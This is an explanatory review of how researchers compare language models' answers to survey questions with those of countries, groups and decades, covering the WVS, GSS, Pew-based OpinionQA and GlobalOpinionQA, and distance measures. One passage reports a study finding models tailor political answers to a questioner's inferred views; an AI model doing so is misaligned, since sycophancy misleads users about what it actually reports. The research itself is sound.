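# Measuring which era and population a language model's moral views reflect

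## How survey questions are used to locate a model's moral views

People ask large language models moral questions, such as whether abortion should be legal or how much grown children owe their parents. Populations disagree on such questions, and views within a country can change in a generation, so a model's answers will resemble the views of some countries, social groups and decades more than others. Since the early 2020s, researchers have tried to establish which ones, usually by giving a model the same multiple-choice questions that pollsters give people and comparing the two sets of answers.

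Surveying a model this way does not require it to hold beliefs, since "moral views" means only a pattern in its answers. However, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) reviewed the field in *The Potential and Challenges of Evaluating Attitudes, Opinions, and Values* and found that different ways of prompting a model and extracting its answer can give inconsistent results.

### The surveys

Survey questions are convenient for comparing a model's moral views with people's because their wording and answer options are fixed and thousands of people have already answered them. Repeated surveys also provide answers from different dates. Researchers repeatedly use four sources.

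The World Values Survey (WVS) has the widest reach, having covered more than 120 countries since it began in 1981, according to the Center for Political Studies' *World Values Survey* page. A new round, or wave, takes place about every five years. Interviewers visit a representative sample of adults, normally aged 18 and over, in their homes and work through a standard questionnaire (WVS Indonesia, *The World Values Survey*). Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, count 66 countries and regions in the seventh wave, each with more than 1,000 respondents. They also note that countries reuse their earlier translations of repeated questions, which lowers the risk that a new translation will look like a change of opinion. An eighth wave started in January 2024, but its data were still unreleased when Saha, Khurana and colleagues (2026)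 compared models with the WVS in *ChronoCulture*, so comparisons of this kind currently stop at 2022.

The General Social Survey (GSS) covers only the United States but goes back further, to 1972. NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, ran it almost every year until 1994 and has run it roughly every second year since. Each round sampled about 1,500 people at first and about twice that from 1994. The survey represents adults living in households, so it leaves out people in institutions. Until 2004 it also left out anyone who could not do the interview in English. NORC avoids changing the wording of old questions, as it explains in *What's New in 2024*, but it has changed how it conducts the interviews. Most were face to face until the pandemic, when the 2021 round moved largely to the web. The 2022 and 2024 rounds mixed web, telephone and face-to-face interviews. Small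 shifts in the most recent figures may therefore be partly due to the change in interview method.

Research institutes in Australia, Germany, Great Britain and the United States founded the International Social Survey Programme (ISSP) in 1984. According to GESIS's *Welcome to the International Social Survey Programme*, it has 45 member institutions, one per country, and has run surveys every year since 1985. Each year's survey has about 60 questions on a single topic, and national teams usually add them to a larger survey (in the United States, the GSS). Topics repeat roughly once a decade. For example, the surveys covered family and gender roles in 1988, 1994, 2002, 2012 and 2022.

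The Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, supplies the remaining data. OpinionQA, a widely used set of questions for testing models, is based on Pew's American Trends Panel, which surveys people in the United States. A second set, GlobalOpinionQA, combines questions from the WVS and Pew's Global Attitudes Survey, which covers many countries.

Researchers can use any of these surveys to compute a response distribution, which is the share of people who chose each answer option. They normally drop the "don't know" answers first. Many also weight the respondents, so that if a sample has too few young men, for example, each one counts for more. Saha and colleagues weight respondents this way, while Liu and colleagues give a formula that counts every respondent equally.

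### A moral shift in survey numbers

US opinion on abortion is an example of a moral shift in such data. Since 1977 GSS interviewers have asked whether "it should be possible for a pregnant woman to obtain a legal abortion" if she wants one for any reason. In that first year 37 percent said yes. The share rose slowly over the following decades and passed 50 percent, according to Demo Memo (2022), a blog on American survey data. On a related question, 87 percent already supported legal abortion in 1972 if the pregnancy seriously endangered the woman's health, and large majorities have done so ever since. Americans' views have therefore shifted on one version of the question rather than on abortion in general.

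Short runs of polls are much less reliable guides. AP-NORC's *Support for legal abortion increased since Roe v. Wade was overturned* (2024) reported that the share of adults who wanted their state to allow abortion for any reason had risen from 49 percent in June 2021 to 61 percent in 2024. PBS's *Most U.S. adults think abortion should be legal* reported that the figure was back to about half a year later. A moral shift is a lasting change in how a population judges a moral question, and it takes many polls to distinguish one from a temporary swing.

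All of these questions are about the law, so they capture moral judgement only indirectly. A person can think abortion wrong while wanting it to stay legal. The national average also does not show the large differences between groups. NORC's *Trends in Public Attitudes towards Abortion* (2013) reports that, taking all survey years together, support for abortion "for any reason" was 25.7 points higher among the college-educated than among people who had not finished high school. That gap is about twice the national rise from 37 to 50 percent. A model that gives relatively permissive answers might therefore resemble Americans of a recent year or educated Americans of an earlier one.

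### Measuring the distance between two sets of answers

To say that a model is "closer" to one year than to another, researchers need a measure of distance between response distributions. Comparing only the most common answers can miss large changes in opinion. Saha and colleagues give an example from the WVS, which asked people in Bangladesh whether army rule is a good or bad way of governing the country. "Very bad" was the most common answer in both 1996 and 2018, even though opinion had changed a lot between those years.

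The usual measure is the Wasserstein distance. It treats each distribution as a pile of probability spread along the ordered answer options, and it counts how much probability must move, and how many steps, to turn one pile into the other. For ordered options there is a simple way to calculate it. Add up each distribution from the first option onwards to get running totals, take the gap between the two running totals at each option, and sum the gaps. Dividing by the number of steps on the scale (the number of options minus one) puts the result between 0 and 1. For a question with K evenly spaced options, where F and G are the running totals of the two distributions:

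W = ( |F₁ − G₁| + |F₂ − G₂| + … + |F₍K−1₎ − G₍K−1₎| ) / (K − 1)

The Bangladesh figures, in percent, work out as follows.

| Answer | 1996 | 2018 | Running total, 1996 | Running total, 2018 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very good | 1.0 | 13.1 | 1.0 | 13.1 | 12.1 |
| Fairly good | 5.8 | 25.9 | 6.8 | 39.0 | 32.2 |
| Fairly bad | 23.1 | 22.2 | 29.9 | 61.2 | 31.3 |
| Very bad | 70.1 | 38.9 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

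The gaps add up to 75.6 percentage points, or 0.756. Dividing by the three steps between the four options gives a distance of about 0.25. Because all the movement is in the same direction, this means the average answer moved about three quarters of a step, out of a possible three, towards approval of army rule. A distance of 1 would mean that everybody had moved from one end of the scale to the other. Saha and colleagues treat any distance up to 0.03 as no real change, since survey sampling alone can produce a difference of that size.

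The most common answer can also mislead by changing when the overall distribution of answers barely does. When the ISSP asked Americans how much conflict there was between the unemployed and people with jobs, the most common answer changed from "not very strong" in 1987 to "strong" in 1992. The distance between the two years' distributions was only 0.024.

The same arithmetic applies to moral questions as to political ones like army rule. Gallup (2024) sorts Americans' views on abortion into four ordered positions: legal under any circumstances, legal under most, legal only in a few, and illegal in all. In 2019 the shares were 25, 13, 39 and 21 percent, and in 2024 they were 35, 16, 33 and 12 percent. Among people with an opinion, the distance between the two years' answers is about 0.11. For a question with only two options, like the GSS question, the distance is the difference between the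 two percentages for the same option.

Many studies report an alignment score, which is 1 minus the scaled distance, averaged over all the questions. A score of 1 means the distributions are identical. Even a high score is hard to interpret without a baseline, such as the score of a uniform guess or of another population. On the army question, the Bangladeshi answers from 1996 score 0.75 against those from 2018. A model that put 25 percent on every option, which requires no knowledge of Bangladesh, would score 0.88 against the same 2018 answers.

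### Getting a response distribution from a model

A survey produces a distribution of answers because many people respond, but a model is a single program, so researchers have to decide what should count as its distribution. The choice depends partly on how developers make these systems. A base model has learned only to predict text. Post-training then turns it into an assistant by training it on example answers and on people's judgements of which answers are better. The training cutoff is the date of the latest text a model was trained on, so the model cannot have learned of an opinion poll published later. Liu and colleagues describe text prediction as giving a model a statistical starting point on human opinion, which post-training then pushes towards the preferences of the people who supplied the judgements.

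One way to get a response distribution is to read the model's token probabilities. A model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). If the prompt ends where an answer letter should come, the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" can serve as the distribution. The early studies used this method, but it requires access to the probabilities, which companies do not always provide.

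Another method, repeated sampling, is to ask the model the same question many times and count the answers. This works with any model. But if each answer is a single letter and the sampling settings leave the probabilities unaltered, the share of each answer will approach its token probability as the number of queries grows, so any fault in the token probabilities will also affect the sampled results.

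In recent studies, researchers mostly ask the model for a stated distribution instead. They prompt it to write a percentage for each answer option and use those percentages without adjustment.

*Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) provides the main evidence for preferring stated distributions. The researchers began with a test that has a known answer. They gave the model a biased coin's exact probability of landing heads and told it to simulate a flip. The token probabilities for "H" and "T" were far from the stated odds. The results were much closer when the model wrote a sequence of 30 flips in one reply or stated the percentages.

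They then tested real opinions, using Pew's US polls, cross-national surveys and a new set of questions about which books people would like to read. The models had to reproduce the answers of named groups, such as Democrats or Republicans. They measured error in this experiment as total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. This measure ignores the order of the options, so the figures are not comparable with Wasserstein distances. GPT-4's average error was 0.229 for stated distributions, 0.278 for 30-letter sequences and 0.550 for token probabilities. Giving every option equal weight produced an error of 0.363, so GPT-4's token probabilities did worse than an uninformed guess. This is probably because models tend to put almost all their probability on one or two options, especially after post-training, whereas human answers are more spread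 out.

This is good evidence against raw token probabilities, but weaker evidence that stated distributions beat every alternative. Flattening GPT-4's token probabilities with a standard mathematical adjustment cut the error to 0.273, nearly closing the gap, although the same adjustment barely helped Llama 3 70B. The 30-letter sequences are also at a disadvantage, because 30 draws are a coarse sample. Even perfect draws from the true human distribution would show an error of 0.115. Meister and colleagues did not test repeated separate queries, although Saha and colleagues cite them on that point. Each of Meister's sequences came from a single reply, in which a model can adjust each letter to the ones before it. The five models in the experiment (GPT-4, GPT-3.5-Turbo, Llama 3 70B and Anthropic's Haiku and Opus) are several generations old.

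### Own-view prompts and population prompts

The wording of the prompt determines whose views the resulting distribution describes. An own-view prompt asks the model the survey question without naming a population, while a population prompt asks how people in a named country, group or year would answer. For instance, Saha and colleagues name France and the year 2010, give a survey question about the environment, and tell the model to "estimate the distribution of responses among people in this country and time period". Other researchers use role play, telling the model to answer as a member of the group.

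An own-view prompt shows what a model says when nobody has told it whom to speak for. A population prompt tests what it knows about other people. These can come apart completely. A model might report correctly that 37 percent of Americans supported abortion for any reason in 1977 and still, asked the bare question, answer yes every time. Its knowledge of 1977 would then reveal nothing about the year its own answers resemble. In practice the two kinds of prompt do give different results. GPT-5's alignment score with China was 0.83 when the prompt named no country and 0.90 when it told the model to answer as a member of that country, in the experiments by Liu and colleagues. (Rewording the question or reordering its options can change a model's answers too.)

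The evidence for stated distributions comes entirely from prompts that name a population, such as Democrats or Republicans. Error can be measured for these prompts because a survey has recorded how those groups answered. No survey records a model's own view, so no comparable test can show which method measures it best. Stated distributions are also ambiguous when the prompt names no population. Token probabilities describe the model's behaviour because they give the chance of each answer. Percentages that a model writes out are themselves an answer, and they could reflect the model's own leaning or its estimate of some unnamed public. Liu and colleagues use stated distributions for prompts that name no population, so their score of 0.83 for GPT-5 and China could reflect either.

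## OpinionQA: comparing models with groups of Americans

The current method of comparing language models with survey respondents dates from 2023. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) asked nine models questions from Pew surveys of Americans, a set they called OpinionQA, and checked whose answers the models' answers matched. They interpreted a model's answers as reflecting the people involved in making it.

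### The questions and the models

Pew's American Trends Panel is a series of polls, each typically with about 100 multiple-choice questions and thousands of respondents. Santurkar and colleagues took 15 of these polls, containing 1,498 questions on subjects such as guns, privacy, health and personal relationships. Pew's data include each respondent's answers and details such as age, income, religion and party, so the researchers could compute a response distribution for the whole US public and one for each of 60 groups, such as Democrats, widowed people or people aged 65 and over.

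Six of the models came from OpenAI and three from AI21 Labs, an Israeli company. Four were base models (OpenAI's ada and davinci, and AI21's j1-grande and j1-jumbo), and the other five had gone through post-training. The most important of those five for what follows is text-davinci-003, a GPT-3 model that OpenAI had trained with human feedback.

Each prompt contained a question, its lettered answer options and the word "Answer:". The researchers took the model's token probabilities for the letters and rescaled them to add up to 1. One of their examples asks how much easy legal access to guns contributes to gun violence. When prompted to answer as a Democrat, text-davinci-003 gave log probabilities of −0.6 (55 percent) for "a great deal", −0.8 (45 percent) for "a fair amount" and less than −13 (practically zero) for each of the two remaining options.

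Some answer options do not fit on an ordered scale. Pew lets people decline to answer, and the researchers left these refusals out of the distance calculation and compared them separately. If the last option was a hedge such as "about the same", they placed it in the middle of the scale.

### Representativeness, steerability and consistency

The study uses three measures, all based on the alignment score. A(D₁, D₂; Q) is the alignment score between two sets of response distributions, D₁ and D₂, over a set of questions Q.

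Representativeness is the alignment score between a model's answers to own-view prompts and the answers of the public:

R = A(D_model, D_public; Q)

Comparing the model with a group G instead of the public gives the model's representativeness for that group. No model can score 1 for every group, because groups such as Democrats and Republicans disagree with each other.

Steerability measures how well a model matches a group when the prompt tells it to. The researchers tried three population prompts. One showed the model an earlier survey question in which the respondent had picked, say, "Democrat". Another contained a short self-description ("I consider myself a Democrat"), and the last told the model outright to answer as a Democrat would. For each question q, the formula keeps whichever prompt c worked best:

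S(G) = (1/|Q|) × Σ_q max_c A(D_model(q; c), D_G(q))

This is generous to the models, since it picks the best prompt after seeing the results.

Consistency asks whether a model resembles the same group on every topic. The researchers sorted the questions into 23 broad topics, found the group that the model matched best on each one, and counted how often it was also the model's best match overall. With T topics:

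C = (1/T) × (number of topics where the best-matching group is the overall best match)

A model that resembled liberals overall but matched some other group best on 10 of the 23 topics would score 13/23, or about 0.57.

### Which Americans the models resembled

Each of the nine models differed more from the US public in its opinions than any of the 60 groups did. *The Politics of Language Models*, a summary published by DeepLearning.AI, gives the main scores.

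| Compared with the US public | Alignment score |
|---|---|
| Average demographic group | 0.949 |
| Least typical demographic group | 0.865 |
| davinci (base model) | 0.791 |
| text-davinci-003 (post-trained) | 0.700 |

The model davinci was about four times as far from the public as the average group was, and text-davinci-003 was about six times as far. This comparison somewhat favours the human groups, because the public's answers include each group's own. In a policy brief on the study, Santurkar and colleagues write that most of the models agreed with the public about as much as Democrats agree with Republicans on climate change, or agnostics with Orthodox Christians on abortion.

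According to *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, the base models' opinions were closest to those of people with lower incomes, political moderates, Protestants and Catholics. The models trained with human feedback had moved towards the opinions of liberal, educated and wealthy people. The post-trained model text-davinci-003 matched the public less well than the base model davinci did, even though post-training was meant to bring models closer to what people want. Some groups were a poor match for every model, including people aged 65 and over, widowed people and Mormons.

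Telling a model to answer as a member of a group slightly improved its match with that group. With such a prompt, text-davinci-003 scored 0.767 against Democrats and 0.748 against Republicans, compared with 0.718 and 0.679 without it. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the scores with the prompt cover only a subset of 500 questions, while the scores without it cover all of them. *Graph-Based Alternatives to LLMs for Human Simulation* (2025) explains that the researchers chose this subset for its large differences between groups. The model matched Democrats better than Republicans both with and without the prompt.

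The lean also varied by topic, with text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 giving liberal answers in general but conservative ones about religion. A label such as "liberal" therefore doesn't describe a model's views on every topic, and a model's political answers are a weak guide to its answers on moral questions that involve religion.

### Leaning to one side and concentrating on one answer

The model text-davinci-003 put more than 99 percent of its probability on approval of Joe Biden. Santurkar and colleagues cite this as an example of a model reflecting only the dominant view of certain groups and not the disagreement within them.

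This is a different fault from leaning to one side. Suppose 55 percent of the public approve of a president. A model that puts 65 percent on approval leans towards him, and its distance from the public is 0.10. A model that puts 99 percent on approval is at a distance of 0.44, even though it also favours the majority's answer. If the second model did this on every question, with 55 percent majorities that were sometimes liberal and sometimes conservative, it would have no overall lean but would still score only 0.56 against the public.

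Concentration also distorts the comparison with groups. If 90 percent of Democrats approve of the president, the model at 99 percent is 0.09 away from them, while the model at 65 percent is 0.25 away. The concentrated model appears close to Democrats on this question because they are nearly unanimous. A model that puts all its probability on one answer will appear closest to whichever group is most united behind that answer.

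Flattening a model's probabilities can partly correct their concentration on too few answers, and it helped GPT-4 in experiments by Meister and colleagues. The most probable answer stays the same after flattening, so the method cannot correct a lean.

Concentrated answers matter just as much when dating a model's views. On the GSS question about abortion for any reason, a model that answers "yes" 99 percent of the time will best fit the most permissive year in the series, and one that answers "no" 99 percent of the time will best fit the least permissive. The closest survey year is therefore weak evidence of the period that shaped the model's answers.

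### Dates and topics

OpinionQA was not designed to identify the period a model's views reflect. According to *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Pew ran the 15 polls between April 2017 and July 2021. The earliest and latest polls both cover guns, but the study averages over all the polls and does not test whether a model fits one year better than another. Four years is also a short time in which to observe a moral shift.

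The models may match people over 65 poorly because the models reflect recent attitudes, because older people wrote less of the training text, or because few older people worked as raters during post-training. The data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Later work with Pew's polls has the same difficulty. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) compared a 2019 poll with models trained on text up to 2024–2025. They say it is unclear whether the models simulate the opinions of one era or a blend of several.

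OpinionQA also has few moral questions. By the study's count of topics, four questions concern abortion and ten concern sexuality, together less than 1 percent of the set. A few of the others have moral content, but the overall scores mostly reflect views on politics, technology, health and daily life. The scores cover only English-language questions and Americans' views. Santurkar and colleagues add that a model's choice among fixed options may not match what it tells users in open conversation.

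### Whether newer models still lean left

The nine models in the 2023 study are long out of date. Later studies have repeated parts of its design on newer models, though usually with different questions or a different way of getting a distribution of answers.

*Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) comes closest to repeating the own-view test. It reports how far the answers of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, were from those of Democrats. The answers moved away from the Democrats' by about 0.03 on a 0-to-1 scale when the prompt presented the person asking as an ordinary American or a retiree, but barely moved when it presented them as a student. So the models' answers to a plain prompt are modestly to the left of those an ordinary citizen would get.

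Cues that the person asking was a conservative had a far larger effect, moving the answers 0.47 away from the Democrats'. The models also seem to guess the questioner's politics when the prompt gives no cues. Asked which answer a questioner would prefer in that case, they named the Democratic-leaning one 75 percent of the time. Part of the left lean in own-view answers may therefore come from tailoring them to an assumed questioner. This makes it harder to say that a model has one set of default views to compare with a population.

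*Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) scored the stated distributions of five models on OpinionQA. All five matched people aged 18 to 29 better than people over 65, but the gap varied a lot. Claude 3.5 scored 0.925 for the younger group and 0.921 for the older one, while the much smaller OLMo 2 7B scored 0.689 and 0.621. Claude's scores are far above the 0.700 of text-davinci-003, but the 2023 study that scored text-davinci-003 used token probabilities instead of stated distributions, so the difference does not establish that Claude's own views are closer to the public's.

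### Whether newer models still concentrate on one answer

Grief-Albert and colleagues tested the effects of both post-training and the method. They took 59 questions from a Pew poll on economic issues, one of the 15 polls in OpinionQA, and used three pairs of models, each with a base and a post-trained version. In one task, the model answered in its own words as a single interviewee, without seeing the options, and another model sorted the replies into Pew's categories. In the other, the model stated percentages for the whole population. The table shows their average distances, which cover the general public and six named groups, converted into alignment scores.

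| Model | Base, answering as a person | Post-trained, answering as a person | Post-trained, stating percentages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.88 |

When the models answered as individuals, post-training made the match worse in every pair, as it had for davinci and text-davinci-003. The post-trained models' replies were also much more alike, and making the sampling more random did not fix this. When the models stated percentages instead, most or all of the disadvantage disappeared for two of the three post-trained models. Claude Opus 4.6, which took only the percentage task, scored 0.91. Companies do not release the base versions of their leading models, so outside researchers cannot run the same comparison on them.

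A uniform guess scored 0.81 on these questions. In the 2023 results, davinci scored 0.79 across all 15 polls. The two figures cover different questions, but a score near 0.8 may reflect very little real resemblance between a model's answers and those of Americans.

In *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026) found the same difference between methods on another survey. They used 84 policy questions from the 2022 Cooperative Election Study, which sampled about 60,000 American adults, and divided respondents into 20 groups by ideology, gender and race. They asked GPT-4o-mini to answer each question 20 times as a member of each group, and separately to state the group's distribution of answers. The stated distribution was closer to the human one in 77 percent of the 1,680 combinations of question and group. Its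 average distance from the human distribution was 0.09, compared with roughly 0.20 for the repeated answers.

The repeated answers did worse mainly because GPT-4o-mini often gave the same one all 20 times. When a group was nearly unanimous, the repeated answers could be the better prediction. We can learn little about current models from the study, because GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024. The study also used only population prompts. The survey came out before the model's training cutoff, so some of the survey results may have been in the training text.

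Evidence on the newest models comes mostly from South Korea. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) asked six models, including GPT-6-sol and Claude Haiku 5.5, to choose between two positions on eight policy questions. When given no description of a person to imitate, GPT-6-sol never chose the position on economic support that 56 percent of Koreans preferred, and always chose the position on work and family that 61 percent preferred. Across the eight questions, its answers differed from Korean opinion by an average of 41 percentage points, compared with 9 for guessing an even split every time.

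Some of this comes from the sampling setting Jang and colleagues used, which always picks the model's most probable answer. But when they gave GPT-6-sol descriptions of 640 Koreans to imitate, the average error stayed at 31 points with normal random sampling. They found a similar mismatch when they compared simulated Americans with Pew's data. Models newer than those of 2023 clearly still concentrate their answers, at least when they have to give one answer at a time.

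### Whether newer models can answer as a named group

In the Korean study, adding a person's sex, age, education and region to the prompt cut GPT-6-sol's average error from 39 points to 30, but the model predicted the direction of differences between groups no better than chance. There were 110 comparisons in which one group of Koreans favoured a position more than another did. The simulated groups differed in the right direction in 49 of them and in the wrong direction in 51.

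*Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) reports an even weaker effect on Pew's questions. Replacing the entire demographic identity in the prompt changed the model's answers by less than 2 percent of their error and did not reliably move them toward the group's real views. By contrast, Grief-Albert and colleagues found that their post-trained models made the differences between groups about twice as large as they really are. Their base models shrank the differences to about 70 percent of their real size but more accurately reproduced which groups resemble each other.

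Stated distributions do better here too. GPT-4o-mini's were about equally accurate for women and men, and for white and non-white Americans, but Gong and colleagues found larger errors in the estimated average opinion of conservatives than in that of moderates or liberals.

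## GlobalOpinionQA: comparing models with the publics of many countries

OpinionQA can compare a model's answers with those of groups of Americans, such as Democrats and Republicans, but not with those of people in other countries, such as Russia. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) made the international comparison with a second set of questions, GlobalOpinionQA. The researchers, who worked at Anthropic, tested one of the company's models by asking it the questions as written, in translation, and with a country named in the prompt.

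### The questions and the model

GlobalOpinionQA contains 2,556 multiple-choice questions, 2,203 from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the seventh wave of the World Values Survey. Most are about politics, policy or particular countries. A minority are moral questions, such as whether sex between unmarried adults is acceptable. For each question, the dataset gives the percentage of respondents in each country who chose each option.

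Durmus and colleagues do not name their model, but *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) identifies it as Claude. Its training text was mostly English. It was then post-trained on the preference judgements of mostly North American people and with Constitutional AI, a method in which an AI judges a model's answers against a written list of principles. Some of those principles encouraged the model to consider perspectives from outside the US, so it was unclear in advance which way its answers would lean.

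The researchers read the response distribution from the model's token probabilities. They began the model's reply themselves, ending with an opening bracket, so that the next token should be the letter of an option. When the model could write freely, it sometimes hedged. For example, when asked about unmarried sex, it chose "depends on the situation" and added that, as an AI system, it had no personal beliefs on such issues. Shuffling the options left the main conclusions largely unchanged.

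### A measure that ignores the order of the options

To compare the model with each country, Durmus and colleagues used the Jensen-Shannon distance instead of the Wasserstein distance. The calculation starts by averaging the two response distributions, P and Q, option by option, to get a midpoint M. It then measures how far P and Q each are from the midpoint, averages the two results and takes the square root:

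JS(P, Q) = √( ½ Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ / mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ / mᵢ) ), where mᵢ = ½(pᵢ + qᵢ)

With base-2 logarithms, the distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no option in common. The similarity score is 1 minus this distance, averaged over questions.

The similarity score does not depend on the order of the answer options. Suppose 70 percent of a country's people "completely agree" with a statement, and 10 percent choose each of "mostly agree", "mostly disagree" and "completely disagree". One model puts 70 percent on "mostly agree" and 10 percent on each other option, while another puts the 70 percent on "completely disagree". Both get a similarity score of 0.40, although the first is nearly right and the second gives the opposite of the country's majority opinion. Their alignment scores, which use the Wasserstein distance, would be 0.80 and 0.40.

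The choice of measure can change a study's conclusions. Grief-Albert and colleagues scored the same answers from base models in two ways. The models beat a uniform guess in 20 of 21 comparisons under the Wasserstein distance, but in only 11 of 21 under total variation, which, like the Jensen-Shannon distance, ignores the order of the answer options. Order also matters for dating a model's views, because a measure that ignores it can give the same similarity score to a model whose answers are one step more permissive than a country's and a model at the opposite end of the scale.

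The Jensen-Shannon distance suits questions whose options have no order. In one such question, respondents choose from a list of countries the one they would trust most to stop killings abroad. Even the ordered scales would need some cleaning before anyone could apply the Wasserstein distance, since at least one 0-to-10 question was shown to the model with "very important" (the 10) listed between 1 and 2.

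Similarity scores from different studies are rarely comparable. Ryan and colleagues, for example, used the Jensen-Shannon divergence rather than its square root, the Jensen-Shannon distance. A distance of 0.6 in another study therefore corresponds to a divergence of 0.36 in theirs.

### The question as written

When asked for its own view, the model gave answers most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Durmus and colleagues think this is probably because the training text and the human feedback were mostly in English.

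One example question is whether a good democracy or a strong economy is more important. The table gives the share choosing the economy, along with similarity scores calculated as if everyone else had chosen democracy.

| | Chose "a strong economy" | Similarity to the model | Similarity to an even split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 1.4% | – | – |
| United States | 41.2% | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| Turkey | 48.7% | 0.49 | 0.99 |
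| Russia | 83.1% | 0.22 | 0.70 |

The model is closest to Americans here, but an even split between the two options would have been much closer to all three publics. Santurkar and colleagues found the same concentration on one answer with OpinionQA, and it could account for some of the model's overall resemblance to Western countries.

The lean toward the United States shows up in other models. Ryan and colleagues tested nine open models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families on 245 of the questions. The post-trained Llama 2 Chat's answers were closer to those of people in the United States than to those of people in Jordan, China or Nigeria, but by only 3 to 5 percentage points.

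Newer models' moral views may be closer to what the models think Americans believe than to what Americans actually believe. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, used a survey in which more than 25,000 people in 90 societies rated how acceptable 150 everyday scenarios were, such as a particular behaviour at a party or a funeral. They had GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro estimate each society's ratings, and also rate the scenarios with no society named. For three of the four models, the ratings with no society named were closest to the model's own estimates for the United States, and for the fourth they were second closest. When those same ratings were compared with people's actual answers, the United States ranked only between 4th and 24th closest.

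### Translating the question

Durmus and colleagues also asked the model the questions in Russian, Chinese and Turkish. When asked in Russian, the model still gave answers closer to those of the United States, Canada and some European countries than to those of Russia. The switch to Russian might have drawn out Russian opinions, because a model may pick up the opinions of the people who wrote its training text.

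The model sometimes gave opposite answers depending on whether the prompt named a country or was written in that country's language. One question asks whether people should be free to call publicly for violent protests, or whether the government should be able to stop people from doing so. Among respondents in Turkey, 57 percent favoured letting the government stop them. The model gave the same answer when asked in English how someone from Turkey would respond, but it chose free speech when asked in Turkish with no country named.

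The model translated the questions itself, so bad translations could explain the result. This seems unlikely to be the main reason, since native speakers among the researchers rated 100 translated questions between 4.6 and 4.9 out of 5 on average. But even a good translation can differ from the wording that interviewers read out in Moscow or Istanbul. The result also may not hold for newer models, since Eriksson and colleagues found that prompts in local languages modestly improved estimates of a society's norms.

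### Naming a country

In the remaining experiment, the researchers put a population prompt before each question, "How would someone from Russia answer the following question" (or the same with one of five other countries). This worked much better than translation. When the prompt named China or Russia, the model's answers became more similar to that country's than to any other's.

On some questions, however, the model was badly wrong. About 31 percent of Russians, and about the same share of Americans, called sex between unmarried adults morally unacceptable. With no country named, the model gave that answer a probability of 0.8 percent and gave "depends on the situation" 67.3 percent. The question's wording mentions only the other three options, so respondents probably had to volunteer "depends", while the model's prompt listed it. With Russia named, the model gave "unacceptable" 73.9 percent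 and "acceptable" 0.5 percent, though 42.1 percent of Russians chose "acceptable". Its explanation cited traditional Russian family values and Orthodox Christian morality.

Durmus and colleagues say answers like this may reflect stereotypes. They suggest the model may have seen too little text about some countries and learned only superficial associations between those countries and certain values. On this view, a model's answers can move closer to a country's real opinions on average and still be based on stereotypes of its people.

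### Telling a stereotype from knowledge

A high percentage on one answer doesn't prove that the model is stereotyping. The prompt is about how "someone" from Russia would respond. If 60 percent of Russians held a view, the best guess about any one Russian would be that view every time, so a model that had learned the survey results perfectly might put nearly all its probability there. A better test is whether the model concentrates on the most common answer. It did so on the question about calls for violent protest in Turkey, so that answer could reflect what it had learned about the majority view. But it concentrated on "unacceptable" for unmarried sex in Russia, even though more Russians chose "acceptable" than "unacceptable".

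A stereotype can also exaggerate a difference that really exists. *Examining Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics* (2025) tests for this "kernel of truth" in models' beliefs about Republicans and Democrats. Applied to two countries, the idea is that

believed share in A = real share in A + γ × (real share in A − real share in B)

where γ is 0 for an accurate belief and positive for an exaggerated one. The Russian example doesn't fit this pattern if the comparison is with Americans. The real difference between the two countries is about zero, and no value of γ can turn zero into a gap of 43 points. Comparing Russia with the rest of the world makes the model's answer look worse. According to the Pew Research Center, the median share calling unmarried sex unacceptable was 46 percent across 40 countries, so Russians were less disapproving than people in a typical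 country.

This is strong evidence of an error on one question, but the researchers chose it as an illustration, so it cannot show how common such errors are. Measuring that takes many countries and questions. A model that knows the survey results should rank countries correctly and get the size of the gaps between them right.

Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, ran this kind of test with 42 questions from the European Social Survey and 30 countries. The models were small (Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B), and the detailed results are mostly for Qwen. When the prompt gave only a person's gender and age, Qwen's simulated country averages were uncorrelated with the real ones. Adding the country's name raised the typical correlation to 0.52, but the simulated countries differed from one another only about a fifth as much as the real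 ones. Averaging neighbouring countries' real results predicted a country's level of opinion with less than a third of the error of Qwen's full simulation.

Wang also put the wrong country's name into people's profiles. The model's answers then matched people's real countries less well, but matched the named countries hardly any better. If the name had led the model to use knowledge of that country's opinions, answers for profiles labelled "Norway" should have matched Norwegians' answers. The rest of each profile still contained clues to the real country, which makes this result harder to interpret.

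Some apparent stereotypes may be formatting errors. Qwen ranked countries almost exactly backwards on whether gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish, and it did the same, less severely, on ten other questions. In nearly all these cases, the numbers on the answer scale ran against the direction of the question, and the prompt did not define them. When Wang labelled the two ends of the scale in words, the reversal largely disappeared.

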